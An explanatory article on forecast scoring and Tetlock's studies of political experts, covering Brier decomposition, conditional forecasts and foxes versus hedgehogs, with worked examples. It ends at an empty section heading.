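# Expert political judgment research and whether policy intuition can be trusted

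## What policy judgment is and how a forecast is scored

Policy judgment is the ability to decide well about policy. Ministers, legislators, civil servants, lobbyists and analysts all claim to have some, usually citing years of experience. Much of their judgment is intuitive, meaning that it comes to mind without conscious reasoning about the cues behind it. For example, a veteran legislative aide reads the first page of a bill and feels that it will die in committee. Psychologists have long asked how far people should rely on such feelings. Philip Tetlock collected thousands of forecasts from political experts and checked them against events, while Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein identified the conditions under which intuition becomes a skill.

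Whether an expert's policy judgment can be trusted depends on the task. Suppose a bill would require chemical plants to report every spill to a regulator. An adviser may have to predict whether the bill will pass. She may also have to predict whether serious spills will become rarer if it does. This is a conditional forecast, a prediction of what will happen if someone takes a certain action. Choosing what to work on is a separate task that comes before either forecast, when somebody decides that this bill deserves her time and that, say, the inspectors' budget does not. She or the minister she advises also has to weigh cleaner rivers against the closure of small plants that couldn't afford to comply, which is a matter of values.

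An aide who has counted votes for twenty years may be very good at predicting whether a bill will pass, but no better than a newspaper reader at judging what the law will do to a river. The tasks also differ in how easily anyone can check the answers. Predictions of events are the easiest to check, and forecasters developed their scoring methods for them.

### Turning a prediction into a number

People in policy debates seldom make claims that anyone could mark right or wrong. *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) finds that clashing predictions underlie these debates, but that they are vague. "Might happen" can stand for a probability as low as 10% or as high as 90%. A forecast can be scored once it names an event, a deadline and a probability. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues),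 which scored forecasts from 1988 and 1997 about nuclear weapons and national borders, describes a clairvoyance test for questions. A person who could see the future should be able to answer without asking what the question means. "Will the bill become law by 31 December?" passes this test, but "Will the bill make progress?" does not.

The usual way to grade such forecasts comes from meteorology. Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau wanted a grading scheme that forecasters could not play. Under a badly chosen rule, Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, observed, a forecaster may find it easier to study the rule than the weather, and may end up forecasting something other than what he expects. In its present form for yes-or-no questions, the Brier score is the average squared gap between the stated probabilities and what happened:

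Brier score = (1/N) Σ (fᵢ − xᵢ)²

Here N is the number of forecasts, fᵢ is the probability the forecaster gave on question i, and xᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives a bill a 90% chance of passing scores (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 on that question if it passes and 0.81 if it fails. Someone who answers 50% to every question scores 0.25 regardless of the outcomes.

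Because the gap is squared, forecasters have no reason to hedge. Suppose a forecaster believes that the chance of an event is p and reports q. Her expected score is p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q², which rearranges to p(1 − p) + (q − p)². Her report doesn't affect p(1 − p), and (q − p)² is smallest when q equals p, so she does best by reporting what she believes. If the gap were not squared, a forecaster who believed the chance was 60% would do best to report 100%. Statisticians call a scoring rule strictly proper when only honest reporting gives the best expected score.

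Published Brier scores use different scales, so anyone comparing them should check which one was used. Brier added up the squared gaps between forecast and outcome for every possible answer, both "rain" and "no rain", so his scores run from 0 to 2. The forecasting tournament that the US intelligence community launched in 2011 used the same kind of sum, which Merkle and Hartman (2018) describe in detail in *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments*. For a yes-or-no question, halving such a score converts it to the 0-to-1 scale.

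### Baselines

A forecaster may get a low score only because the questions were easy. The WWRP/WGNE Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research, an international group of weather scientists, therefore defines skill as accuracy relative to a reference forecast that takes no skill to make. A simple rule used as the reference forecast is called a baseline.

Research on political forecasting often uses two baselines. The "no change" baseline assigns zero probability to any departure from the present state of affairs. The "base rate" baseline assigns every event in a class the same probability, equal to how often such events happen in comparable cases. Meteorologists call these baselines persistence and climatology.

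If a researcher computes the base rate after the fact, the base-rate rule uses information that no forecaster had at the time. Tetlock and colleagues call this an unfair advantage in their own long-range comparison. The advantage can be small. In Brier's worked example, it rained on three of ten occasions. Answering 30% every time would have scored 0.42 on his doubled scale, and answering 20%, as someone relying on past climate might have done, would have scored 0.44. The actual forecasts scored 0.19.

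### Ten bills and three forecasters

Suppose ten bills are pending and one passes. Forecaster A gives each bill a 10% chance of passing. Forecaster B gives 50% to two bills, including the one that passes, and 0% to the rest. Forecaster C gives 90% to three bills, including the one that passes, and 10% to the other seven.

A's score is (0.81 + 9 × 0.01) / 10 = 0.09. A in effect applied the base rate with hindsight, since 10% is exactly the share of bills that passed. B scores (0.25 + 0.25) / 10 = 0.05. C scores (0.01 + 2 × 0.81 + 7 × 0.01) / 10 = 0.17. This is worse than both A and the "no change" rule, which gives every bill 0% and scores 0.10.

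The bare totals suggest that C is simply ignorant, yet C put the one successful bill on a shortlist of three. To separate what a forecaster can tell apart from how well she chooses her numbers, researchers use a decomposition that the meteorologist Allan Murphy published in 1973:

Brier score = calibration error + uncertainty − resolution

Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match observed frequencies. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives bills a 30% chance of passing, about 30% of them pass. Discrimination is how well a forecaster gives higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that do not. It corresponds to the resolution term of the score. The uncertainty term depends only on the questions.

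To compute the terms, sort the forecasts into groups that share the same stated probability. Let group k contain nₖ forecasts at probability fₖ, let x̄ₖ be the share of events in that group that happened, and let x̄ be the share that happened overall. Then:

- calibration error = (1/N) Σ nₖ(fₖ − x̄ₖ)²
- uncertainty = x̄(1 − x̄)
- resolution = (1/N) Σ nₖ(x̄ₖ − x̄)²

C gave three bills a 90% chance of passing, and one of them passed. C gave the other seven a 10% chance, and none passed. The calibration error is [3 × (0.9 − 0.333)² + 7 × (0.1 − 0)²] / 10, or about 0.103. Uncertainty is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.090. Resolution is [3 × (0.333 − 0.1)² + 7 × (0 − 0.1)²] / 10, or about 0.023.

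| Forecaster | Calibration error | Uncertainty | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: 10% for every bill | 0 | 0.090 | 0 | 0.09 |
| B: 50% for two, 0% for eight | 0 | 0.090 | 0.040 | 0.05 |
| C: 90% for three, 10% for seven | 0.103 | 0.090 | 0.023 | 0.17 |
| "No change": 0% for every bill | 0.010 | 0.090 | 0 | 0.10 |

A is perfectly calibrated but cannot tell one bill from another, while C can to some degree but scores worse than the base rate because it is overconfident. If C had given the three bills on its shortlist 33% each and the rest 0%, it would have had no calibration error and a score of about 0.067, clearly better than A's. C could therefore improve by changing its probabilities, without learning more about legislatures.

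Siegert (2013), in *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition*, gives the general condition that a forecast beats the base rate only if its resolution is larger than its calibration error. In his artificial example, which resembles C, the forecaster states the correct probability whenever the true chance is 45% or less, but says 100% when it is 55%. This overstatement alone produces a calibration error of about 0.034, which exceeds the resolution of about 0.029, so a constant forecast of the base rate does better.

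The uncertainty term reflects what *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025) calls the general difficulty of the forecasting problem, so it can be used to compare scores from different sets of questions. A score of 0.09 shows no skill on these ten bills, but it would be excellent on a set of close elections in which half the events happen, where uncertainty is 0.25.

Resolution depends on how well a forecaster's groups separate events with different frequencies, even when the labels are backwards. Someone who gave 100% to every bill that failed and 0% to the bill that passed would have full resolution and a very large calibration error, so the terms need to be read together. In the long-range study by Tetlock and colleagues, for instance, specialists in nuclear proliferation scored 0.034 on that subject and non-specialists scored 0.057, and nearly all of the difference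 was in resolution.

Ten bills are far too few to rank real people. If the bill that passed had been one of the eight that B dismissed, B would have scored 0.15 and looked worse than A. Estimates can still be imprecise with larger samples. Siegert simulated his artificial forecaster a hundred times, with 250 forecasts in each run, and the estimates of calibration error had a standard deviation of about 0.012 across runs, more than a third of the true value.

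The decomposition assumes that the events belong to one class, as ten bills roughly do. Merkle and Hartman point out that when a tournament combines coups, oil prices and elections, the choice of which answer counts as the event is arbitrary. Labelling the answers differently changes the base rate, and with it the calibration and discrimination figures. They propose averaging over the possible labellings.

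### Forecasts of what a policy will do

All of this concerns events that the forecaster watches from outside. Much policy advice concerns the consequences of acting. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2015), in *Prediction Policy Problems*, illustrate the difference with two decisions about rain. A person who sees clouds and wonders whether to take an umbrella needs only the chance of rain. A policymaker who faces a drought and wonders whether to pay for a rain dance needs to know whether dancing changes that chance. If π is the payoff, X the action and Y the outcome, the value of doing a little more of X is

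dπ/dX = ∂π/∂X + (∂π/∂Y)(∂Y/∂X)

Estimating ∂π/∂X requires a prediction, because its size depends on what Y turns out to be. Estimating ∂Y/∂X, the effect of the action on the outcome, requires causal knowledge. This effect is zero for the umbrella, which does not influence the weather. Some public decisions resemble the umbrella. For example, a judge deciding whether to release an arrestee before trial needs to predict whether that person will commit a crime. The spill bill is closer to the rain dance, because it is meant to change what follows.

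Ought, a research organisation that wrote conditional questions for the forecasting website Metaculus, holds that every decision involves an implicit conditional forecast. Such forecasts can be partly scored. Metaculus' *Introducing Conditional Pairs* (2023) describes a format in which forecasters answer the same question twice, first assuming that a condition is met and then assuming that it is not. In its example, forecasters gave a 56% chance that the market value of Alphabet, Google's parent company, would fall below $1 trillion if Microsoft's search engine Bing reached a certain market share, and a 44% chance if it did not. Metaculus scores the answer whose condition comes true and drops the other.

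So nobody ever scores the difference between the two answers on a single case, even though that difference is what a policymaker wants to know. The difference also may not be an effect of the policy, because a third factor may drive both the policy and the outcome. For example, legislatures might tend to pass spill laws just after a disaster, when frightened plant managers are already tightening their valves. A forecaster could then be well calibrated about spills in places that pass such laws and still be wrong about what the laws do. To learn the effect, researchers need comparisons across many similar places, or an experiment.

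Scoring is also difficult when the forecast helps decide the policy. Under *futarchy*, an organisation chooses policies by the prices in a prediction market, where traders bet on what will happen. *Delegation and Participation in Decentralized Governance* (2025) explains that if the market does not favour a policy, the organisation closes that market because the event traders were betting on can no longer occur. Nobody can then check whether the traders who expected the policy to do badly were right.

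According to *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021), forecasters do not always have an incentive to report truthfully when the decision-maker simply picks the action with the best forecast. An expert might privately prefer policy P but be able to predict the results of policy Q much more precisely. If she gives a falsely poor forecast for P, she can get Q adopted and score well on it, and nobody can test her forecast for P because P was not tried. A known fix is to give every option some chance of being chosen at random and adjust the scoring to match. Parliaments do not choose between bills at random, so influential advisers remain hard to grade on their conditional forecasts.

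### Choosing problems and weighing values

There is no comparable score for choosing what to work on. If an adviser spends three years on the spill bill, nobody can observe what she would have achieved by working on the inspectors' budget instead, and no later date will settle the question. She can turn parts of the choice into forecasts, such as whether a committee will hold hearings next session or whether the regulator will have the staff to enforce a new duty. The rest resembles research taste, the judgment researchers use to decide which problems, experiments and explanations to pursue.

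Value judgments can't be scored against outcomes. Kleinberg and colleagues treat the payoff as known before the analysis starts, but two ministers who agree on every probability can still disagree about a bill because they weigh rivers and jobs differently. A forecaster can, however, keep such preferences out of the probabilities. People often shade a forecast toward the error they would mind less, and Tetlock and colleagues believe proper scoring discourages this.

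The WWRP/WGNE Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research accepts that deliberate overforecasting may be justified where a miss would have very serious consequences, as with fog at an airport, but warns that squared-error scores penalise it harshly. Most of this conflict can be avoided if the forecaster reports an honest 5% and the airport decides that 5% is enough to prepare for diversions. An accurate forecast can also be useless to the person deciding, as in the group's example of a forecast of clear skies over the Sahara in the dry season.

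A strong record of predicting which bills pass is therefore evidence of skill at that task. It doesn't show how well the same person foresees a policy's effects, chooses which problems to address, or weighs what is at stake. Which of these tasks do people get better at with experience?

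## What Tetlock found about political experts

Philip Tetlock, then a psychologist at the University of California, Berkeley, studied how well experts predict events, the part of policy judgment that is easiest to check. He told Knowledge at Wharton that he ran his first forecasting tournaments in the mid-1980s, before Mikhail Gorbachev led the Soviet Union (*Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'*). He published the results in 2005 as *Expert Political Judgment*.

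Tetlock recruited 284 people who made their living commenting or advising on political and economic trends. Collins reports in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment* that they typically had a doctorate and averaged twelve years of experience in their field. Most of the questions concerned events one, three or five years away. Each expert answered questions both inside and outside their specialty.

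A typical question offered three possible outcomes, and the expert divided ten points among them. For example, a government might lose ground at the next election, hold its position or strengthen it. Economic growth might be below 1.75%, between 1.75% and 3.25%, or higher. An expert who gave six points to the middle band and two to each of the others was stating probabilities of 60%, 20% and 20%.

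Accounts of the study disagree about how many forecasts Tetlock collected. *The Peculiar Blindness of Experts* (2019) gives 82,361 probability estimates, while Tetlock and colleagues give about 29,000 predictions. The larger number probably counts each probability separately, while the smaller one counts each answer to a question. At three probabilities per answer, 82,361 estimates would come from about 27,450 answers. The two totals would match if roughly one in six answers was to a question with only two possible outcomes. A Journal of Accountancy article says the experts answered 82,361 questions, which is therefore probably too high by a factor of almost three.

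### Experts against chance, amateurs and models

Tetlock compared the experts' forecasts with several benchmarks. The weakest was chance, which he nicknamed the chimp and which gave each of the three outcomes a 33% probability. According to Collins, the experts barely beat it.

Experts could get this poor result and still know something. Suppose an expert always gives 80% to a favourite outcome and 10% to each of the other two, and the favourite comes true half the time. By chance it would come true only a third of the time, so this expert knows something. On Brier's original 0-to-2 scale, the expert scores 0.06 when the favourite comes true and 1.46 when it doesn't, for an average of 0.76. The chimp always scores 0.67, which is better. If the same expert had said 50%, 25% and 25%, the average would have been 0.63. The expert loses the comparison because of overconfidence, as forecaster C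 did with the ten bills.

Tetlock's experts also served as the well-read non-specialists, or dilettantes, when they answered questions outside their field. A scholar of the Soviet Union, for example, counted as a dilettante on a question about Canada. LeCompte's *Expert Political Judgment*, a review of the book for investors, reports that experts and dilettantes performed about equally well, though experts overestimated the chance of rare events by more. Deep knowledge of a region therefore added little to an informed professional's accuracy.

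Tetlock used Berkeley undergraduates to represent unsophisticated forecasters, and they did far worse than the experts. Collins notes that commentary on the book rarely mentions this. Together, the results for undergraduates and dilettantes suggest that political knowledge improves forecasts, but that most of the gain comes well before a person becomes a specialist.

Simple rules that extrapolate from the recent past or from base rates were harder to beat. Collins reports that the experts lost to such rules, but LeCompte reports that they beat or tied some of them. Tetlock wrote in the book that he could find no domain in which people "clearly outperformed crude extrapolation algorithms" (quoted in Jost, 2006, *The Perils of Prognostication*). In 2023 Tetlock and colleagues wrote that the experts had trouble beating the base rate on leadership turnover, policy changes and macroeconomic indicators.

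The experts lost by the widest margin to formal statistical models. Tetlock used generalised autoregressive distributed lag models, which predict a quantity from its own past values and those of related quantities. Tetlock's book places human forecasters "distressingly closer to the chimp than to the formal statistical models". Critics have questioned whether the comparisons with chance and statistical rules were fair to the experts.

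These are averages, and some experts did consistently better than others. LeCompte reports that people who were accurate on short-range questions also tended to be accurate on long-range ones and on questions outside their specialty, which luck alone would not produce. Experts' style of thinking predicted who forecast better, but their years of experience and whether they were working in their own field did not.

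### How overconfident the experts were

Events that experts called impossible or nearly impossible happened 15% of the time, according to *The Peculiar Blindness of Experts*, and events they called a sure thing failed to happen more than a quarter of the time. Tetlock told Knowledge at Wharton that this overconfidence was his book's major finding. He said that events to which experts gave a 90% chance happened about 70% of the time.

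Such overconfidence worsens a forecaster's Brier score, which runs from 0 to 1, with lower scores being better. A forecaster who says 90% about events that happen 70% of the time has an average score of 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25, the same as someone who answers 50% to everything. Saying 70% would have lowered the score to 0.21. If Tetlock's round numbers are right, the experts' most confident forecasts scored no better than answering 50% would have, even though the experts had good reason to think those events likely.

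Much of the error was in one direction. LeCompte reports that forecasters gave too much probability to change and too little to the status quo, and that the gap was larger for experts than for dilettantes. A specialist may know so many ways a regime could fall that its survival for another year seems unlikely. This would explain why a rule that predicts more of the same was so hard to beat.

### The dart-throwing chimp

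Popular accounts of these results are harsher than the results themselves. The Journal of Accountancy reported that the forecasts were no more accurate than those of dart-throwing monkeys, and that more specialised forecasters did worse. The science writer Jonah Lehrer wrote that the experts picked the right answer less than 33% of the time and that a chimp would have beaten the vast majority of them. But the experts assigned probabilities rather than picking answers, and an expert who scores near the chimp can still favour the right outcome much more often than chance would, as the example of the overconfident expert shows.

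Tetlock has rejected this reading. In a 2023 paper, he and his colleagues write that reviewers eager to expose false expertise often exaggerated how badly the experts had done, and that the study did not show that the experts forecast no better than a dart-tossing chimp. They still accept that specialists struggled to outperform people from other fields.

In Tetlock's 2005 book, forecasting accuracy fell as events became more distant in time, at a rate that varied with the region, period and subject. The forecasts extended up to five years, and Tetlock and colleagues say the results had no direct bearing on whether anyone can see further. This corrects Daniel Kahneman's claim, in his introduction to Tetlock's talk *How to Win at Forecasting*, that the book had shown accurate long-term political forecasting to be, to a good approximation, impossible.

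The exaggeration had some political use. Michael Gove, a British politician who campaigned to leave the European Union, cited the book as a reason to doubt the experts who opposed him. The evidence gives his argument little support. Doubting an expert's confident forecast is reasonable, but the undergraduates' results suggest that an uninformed guess will usually be worse. A better response is to start from the base rate and treat the expert's "almost certain" as "likely".

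Tetlock also thinks political experts are very good at posing insightful questions, imagining possible futures and sketching options, though his tournaments did not measure these skills. If he is right, experts may be more useful for deciding what a minister should worry about than for estimating how likely it is.

### Forecasts made in 1988 and 1997

Tetlock also asked a few experts about much longer periods. In 1988 and 1997 he asked forecasters how likely various countries were to declare themselves nuclear powers, backed by at least one verifiable test explosion, within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 he also asked which countries' borders would change through secession, war or negotiation. By 2022 the researchers could score the forecasts that reached up to 25 years ahead, though some questions about nuclear war run until 2097. Tetlock and colleagues chose to analyse questions about slow,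 fairly rare changes to give forecasters a reasonable chance of being right, since nobody could be expected to name the US president 25 years ahead.

Four of the 13 participants in 1988 counted as proliferation specialists because they said a good portion of their career had involved nuclear weapons, strategy or proliferation. Of the 34 participants in 1997, 11 counted as proliferation specialists and nine as border specialists. To count as specialists that year, people had to rate their own expertise highly, which Tetlock asked them to do only if they had written on the topic. The other participants were well-educated generalists.

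The table gives average Brier scores on the 0-to-1 scale. The base-rate rule again has the benefit of hindsight.

| Subject and horizon | Base-rate rule | "No change" | Non-specialists | Specialists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, 5 years | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear weapons, 10 years | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Nuclear weapons, 25 years | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Nuclear weapons, all | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.057 | 0.034 |
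| Borders, 5 years | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders, 10 years | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Borders, 25 years | 0.17 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Borders, all | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.092 | 0.097 |

Proliferation specialists clearly beat the generalists. When specialists gave a country more than a 50% chance of going nuclear, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for generalists. Over 25 years they gave Pakistan, North Korea and India average probabilities of 71%, 72% and 75%, while generalists gave each a little over 50%. Specialists also gave lower probabilities than generalists to most of the countries that stayed non-nuclear, such as Taiwan (1% against 7%), so their advantage did not come from predicting proliferation everywhere, as the researchers had suspected it might.

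Border specialists had no such advantage. The small difference in the table favours the generalists, but chance could easily produce a difference of that size. Both groups beat the base-rate rule, so the border specialists had some forecasting skill, but their specialty didn't add to it.

*Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, a reply by Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues to three commentators, reanalysed the forecasts using the area under the curve, which is the chance that a forecaster gave a higher probability to a randomly chosen event that happened than to a randomly chosen one that did not. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1. For nuclear weapons, specialists fell from 0.98 at five years to 0.97 at 25, while generalists fell from 0.93 to 0.89. For borders, accuracy fell from 0.86 to 0.75. Even the lowest score is far above guessing, which the researchers attribute to a mix of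 easy questions and unusually capable forecasters.

Specialised knowledge helped with forecasts about nuclear weapons but not with forecasts about borders. Treisman, one of the commentators, suggested that expertise helps most when the causes of an event are regular, but not so regular that everyone can see them. A state needs certain materials, skills and motives to build a bomb, and a specialist can check for each of them. Borders change for many different local reasons. Few people can claim to know the secessionist politics of Sri Lanka, Nigeria, Iraq, Canada and Spain all at once, so a border "specialist" may have been an outsider on most of the questions.

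Another commentator, Solingen, proposed that the generalists had relied too heavily on a single theory, that states with dangerous neighbours and the means to build a bomb eventually build one. This would explain why they gave higher probabilities than the specialists to Japan, South Korea and Saudi Arabia. The researchers describe a less sweeping rationale from 1997 as prescient. Its writer thought that many states could build a bomb but that powerful forces deterred them, and singled out South Asia and North Korea as places where nationalist feeling would outweigh sanctions. Both commentators offered their explanations after the results were known, so these are hypotheses for the next study.

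### How much weight the follow-up can bear

Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge that their study had small samples, inadequate measures of expertise, a flawed probability scale and a rushed schedule. Forecasters spent about a minute on each country. The scale moved in steps of 0.1, so forecasters had to round a 3% risk down to zero, and 65% of all answers were zeros. The researchers also concede that they picked slow-moving subjects in a fairly calm period of history.

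The comparison of proliferation specialists with generalists uses 126 observations, one for each country at each horizon in each year of the study, but these cover fewer independent events. A country had gone nuclear in only ten of the observations, and five of those ten record the same event, Pakistan's 1998 tests, which count towards several overlapping horizons. The other five come from India and North Korea. The specialists' success at spotting new nuclear powers is therefore based on three countries, two of them neighbours that tested within the same year.

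The researchers tested the possible objection that anybody could have ruled out Sweden or Brazil, and that the specialists merely followed the news more closely. They kept only the hard cases, and the specialists still did better, whether the set contained just the three countries that went nuclear, those three and Iran, or those three and Iran, Iraq, Syria and Libya. This makes it unlikely that the easy questions created the advantage. It doesn't show that the advantage would appear again with other countries in another quarter-century.

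The researchers also examined how forecasters handled accumulating risk. If an event has a 20% chance of happening in each five-year period, and the periods are independent, the chance that it happens at least once in 25 years is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. Most forecasters whose first estimate was 10% or more raised their later estimates by less than this formula requires. The proliferation specialists came closest to it, which the researchers take as a sign that coherent reasoning and accuracy go together. But their regression found no significant link between expertise and how closely people followed the formula, so this part of the argument is weak.

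### Scoring histories that did not happen

Forecasters' scores depend on what actually happened, so their ranking might have changed if a near miss had gone the other way. Tetlock and colleagues therefore rescored the forecasts against alternative histories. Of the countries they considered, they judged that only Iran had a moderately plausible path to a different outcome.

Scoring Iran as if it had been a nuclear-weapon state from 2008 onwards slightly increases the proliferation specialists' advantage. The effect size (here, the average gap between the groups divided by the spread of the gaps) rises from 0.40 to 0.43, because specialists had given Iran a higher probability of acquiring nuclear weapons over 25 years than generalists had, 52% against 46%. Iran was one of the few countries on which the specialists actually did worse, but under this scoring it counts in their favour.

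A larger change instead reduces the specialists' advantage. If Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Libya also get nuclear weapons, the effect size falls to 0.36, because the specialists had been more doubtful than the generalists about Saudi Arabia and Iraq. The specialists still have an advantage, but in their reply to commentators, Tetlock and colleagues expect it would vanish quickly if a nuclear Iran set off a chain reaction of proliferation in the Arab world and beyond. They also think specialist knowledge would have been worth close to nothing if every question had been as hard as the one about Iran. For the border forecasts, the researchers supposed that Quebec, Scotland or Kurdistan had broken away, and the specialists still had no significant advantage or disadvantage.

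The ranking is much more fragile for nuclear war. In 1997, proliferation specialists put the chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat within ten years at 5% on average, and generalists put it at 13%. Over 25 years, the figures were 11% and 18%. No such attack happened, so the specialists have the better scores. If one had happened between 1997 and 2007, the specialists would have scored worse, averaging 0.85 to the generalists' 0.73.

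Tetlock and colleagues point out that this must happen whenever a disaster occurs that experts had considered less likely than other people had. They recommend logarithmic scoring for such risks, with a penalty of −ln(p), where p is the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. The penalty grows without limit as p approaches zero, whereas a Brier score cannot exceed 1, so a forecaster has more reason to avoid calling a catastrophe impossible. But no scoring rule can make up for the shortage of events. On average, specialists gave 25 years without nuclear war an 89% chance and generalists gave it 82%, so the absence of nuclear war is only slight evidence that the specialists had judged the risk better.

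## Foxes and hedgehogs

Style of reasoning was the trait that best predicted which of Tetlock's experts forecast well. He described it with labels from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, who took them from the ancient Greek poet Archilochus's line that the fox knows many things, but the hedgehog knows one big thing. Contemporary Thinkers quotes Berlin as saying that hedgehogs "relate everything to a single central vision", while foxes pursue many ends, "often unrelated and even contradictory". Berlin was writing about literature, mainly Tolstoy. According to *Isaiah Berlin's Hedgehogs and Foxes*, he called the scheme an "enjoyable intellectual game" and thought that writers fitted it "in varying degrees".

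Tetlock made the distinction between hedgehogs and foxes measurable. In his work, a hedgehog is an expert who applies one big idea everywhere, and a fox is one who combines many partial ideas.

### A scale built from thirteen questions

*Quiz*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, reproduces thirteen questionnaire items from the appendix of Tetlock's book. In one, respondents place themselves on Berlin's scale. Some are about politics, such as whether it is more like a cloud (inherently unpredictable) or a clock (predictable with enough knowledge). Most are about general habits, such as making important decisions quickly and confidently, or staying eager to hear another opinion after making up one's mind.

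Tetlock weighted the items using factor analysis, a statistical technique for finding which answers tend to go together. The blog converts his weights into points. Calling oneself a fox adds 7 points, saying one can usually see how both sides of a conflict could be right adds 5, and saying one dislikes questions with many possible answers subtracts 6. Disagreeing with an item reverses the sign of its points, so totals run from −54 (most hedgehog-like) to 54 (most fox-like).

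"Hedgehogs did worse" is shorthand for a tendency along a continuum. Gardner and Tetlock (2011), in *Overcoming Our Aversion to Acknowledging Our Ignorance*, describe the two groups of experts as "overlapping yet statistically distinguishable". The blogger who adapted the quiz, for example, scored −7, a weak hedgehog. Splitting the scale at zero would group this person with someone at −50 rather than someone at 5.

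The items don't cover respondents' beliefs about taxes or war. Tetlock told Knowledge at Wharton that hedgehogs can be libertarians, socialists or environmentalists who expect an apocalypse. According to Overcoming Bias' *Foxes vs Hedgehogs*, none of left–right ideology, education or access to classified information predicted accuracy. Moderates forecast somewhat better than extremists overall, but the difference was small among foxes and very large among hedgehogs. Extreme views therefore seem to reduce accuracy most among people who also reason from a single theory.

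Cognitive style also differs from intelligence, so a brilliant person can be a hedgehog. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Mellers, Stone and colleagues, 2015) defines cognitive style as how people typically think, as opposed to how well they can think.

### What the scale predicted

Overcoming Bias gives results from the book on an index where the average expert scores 0 and higher is better.

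| Forecaster or rule | Score |
|---|---|
| Hedgehogs | −0.025 |
| Chance | −0.010 |
| All experts | 0 |
| Foxes | 0.015 |
| Cautious extrapolation from each case's past | 0.035 |
| Formal statistical models | 0.070 |

Hedgehogs did worse than chance and foxes did better, but cautious extrapolation beat the average fox. The gap between foxes and hedgehogs (0.040) is smaller than the gap between foxes and the statistical models (0.055), so choosing a fox over a hedgehog helps less than using a good model, where one exists. The best foxes' forecasts explained about 20% of the variation in outcomes and the worst hedgehogs' less than 7%, while the models explained 47% on average.

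Collins reports that foxes had better calibration and discrimination than hedgehogs. According to The Scholar's Stage's *Foxes, Hedgehogs, and Forecasting*, 20% of the outcomes hedgehogs called impossible or nearly impossible happened, against 10% for foxes. More than 30% of the outcomes hedgehogs called sure or nearly sure failed to happen, against 20% for foxes. The Brier score squares errors, so if "impossible" means a stated probability of zero, hedgehogs' calibration error on those forecasts is four times that of foxes (0.2² = 0.04 against 0.1² = 0.01).

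Foxes forecast better inside their specialty than outside it, while hedgehogs forecast worse inside it. These opposite effects may explain why specialists and well-read outsiders performed about equally well on average. According to a summary of *Expert Political Judgment*, the foxes' advantage was especially large for long-term forecasts. Over a longer period, there is more time for factors that a hedgehog's big idea leaves out to affect the outcome.

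Better-known experts tended to be less accurate, but the link was mild and, according to Overcoming Bias, not statistically significant. Tetlock attributes it to the media selecting for confidence. In his example, a guest who is sure that fundamentalists will seize power in Saudi Arabia makes better television than one who sees forces on both sides and expects little change. The Dish's *Pundits* (2011) notes that hedgehogs' forecasts are also easier to classify, for example as Keynesian or free-market. The economist Robin Hanson, in his response to Gardner and Tetlock, suggests that audiences like to associate themselves with impressive people who hold clear positions. If so, hedgehogs become famous because of their style, and fame itself need not damage anyone's judgment.

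### How knowledge can make a forecaster worse

*Superforecasting*, a later book by Tetlock and the journalist Dan Gardner, explains how expertise can hurt forecasters. In a passage quoted in Providence's *What Does Fox Think* (2016), it compares the hedgehog's idea to green-tinted glasses. Everything seen through them looks green, so more information raises the hedgehog's confidence without improving accuracy. A specialist has more facts to arrange into a convincing story, and a theory makes it easy to pick the ones that fit. Gardner and Tetlock found traces of this in the experts' explanations, where hedgehogs were more likely to write "moreover" than "however", while foxes often used "but" and "although".

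*The Role of Actively Open-Minded Thinking* (Haran, Ritov and Mellers, 2013) discusses a related source of overconfidence, which is that people tend to focus on the first answer that comes to mind and neglect the alternatives. Foxes seem partly protected because they weigh conflicting considerations, which Tetlock likens to taking a weighted average. An average of several forecasts is usually more accurate than most of the individual forecasts in it.

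Hedgehogs were also slower to learn from surprises. Tetlock compared how much experts changed their minds with how much Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability given new evidence, required them to. Collins reports that foxes made about 59% of the required change and hedgehogs 19%. If the rule required cutting confidence in a theory from 80% to 40%, a typical fox would go down to about 56% and a typical hedgehog to about 72%. Some hedgehogs became more confident when the rule required them to become less confident, or the reverse.

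Suppose a legislature is considering a bill that would require companies to get a licence before releasing their most powerful AI models. Ruth, a policy analyst, has to estimate the chance that it becomes law this year. She reasons from one theory, that AI developers are in a race and will fight anything that slows them down. She knows the companies' lobbying budgets, the bills they have helped to defeat and the names of the executives who have threatened to move abroad. All of this fits her theory, and she estimates 5%. Then the largest developer endorses the bill. Ruth decides that it wants to burden its smaller rivals, which is also a way of competing, so she feels surer of her theory and stays at 5%. But her theory can explain both opposition and support, so it gives her little reason to be sure about the vote.

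Omar starts from the share of comparable bills that pass, which he puts at 15%. He raises his estimate because of the endorsement and a friendly committee chair, lowers it a little because the session is short, and settles on 25%.

Suppose the true chance is 20%. If the bill fails, Ruth scores 0.0025 and Omar 0.0625, so Ruth looks better four times out of five. If it passes, she scores 0.9025 and he scores 0.5625. Over many such bills, Ruth would average 0.1825 and Omar 0.1625. Omar is the better forecaster, but someone who watched only this bill would probably conclude the opposite.

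The analysts also have to predict how companies will respond if the rule passes. Ruth gives a 90% chance that at least one of the three largest developers will release its next major model abroad first. Omar gives 35%, because he thinks companies also care about their customers at home and expect other countries to copy the rule. It is less clear that Tetlock's findings favour Omar here.

### Objections to the distinction

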